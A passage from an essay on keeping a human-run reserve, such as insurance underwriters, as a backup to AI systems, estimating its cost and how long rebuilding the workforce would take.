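People will probably never want to take back most of the work that AI takes over. With the earlier figures, a team worth $12 million at a 20 percent chance of reversal is worth $1.2 million at 2 percent, and nobody knows how to estimate that chance well. The people best able to judge it often have jobs that depend on the answer, as did the weapons designers who defended nuclear testing.

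A reserve can also preserve an outdated solution when a new backup would be better. In Sweden, the Riksbank and a large group of firms agreed to make card payments for essential goods work without an internet connection by July 2026, which gives the country an alternative to cash in an emergency. Insurers might similarly keep a second AI system from a different supplier, which would cost much less than employing people but might make the same mistakes as the first.

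The most serious practical objection to keeping a human-run alternative is that it would not be used regularly. People who only rehearse get no customers, no claims and little feedback, and ambitious recruits are unlikely to join them. To avoid this, insurers could send a random 5 percent of policies to human underwriters. At $40 extra for each of those policies, the cost would average $2 across all policies. This arrangement would keep about 30 of the original 600 underwriters in real work, and their results would provide a continuing check on the AI.

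But thirty people could not quickly replace an industry. If each experienced underwriter can train one beginner every five years, and the beginners then train others, the team doubles every five years and takes about 22 years to reach 600. If each can train three at a time, it still takes about 11 years. A reserve large enough to take over within a year or two of a disaster would have to handle a much larger share of the policies in ordinary years, and would cost correspondingly more.
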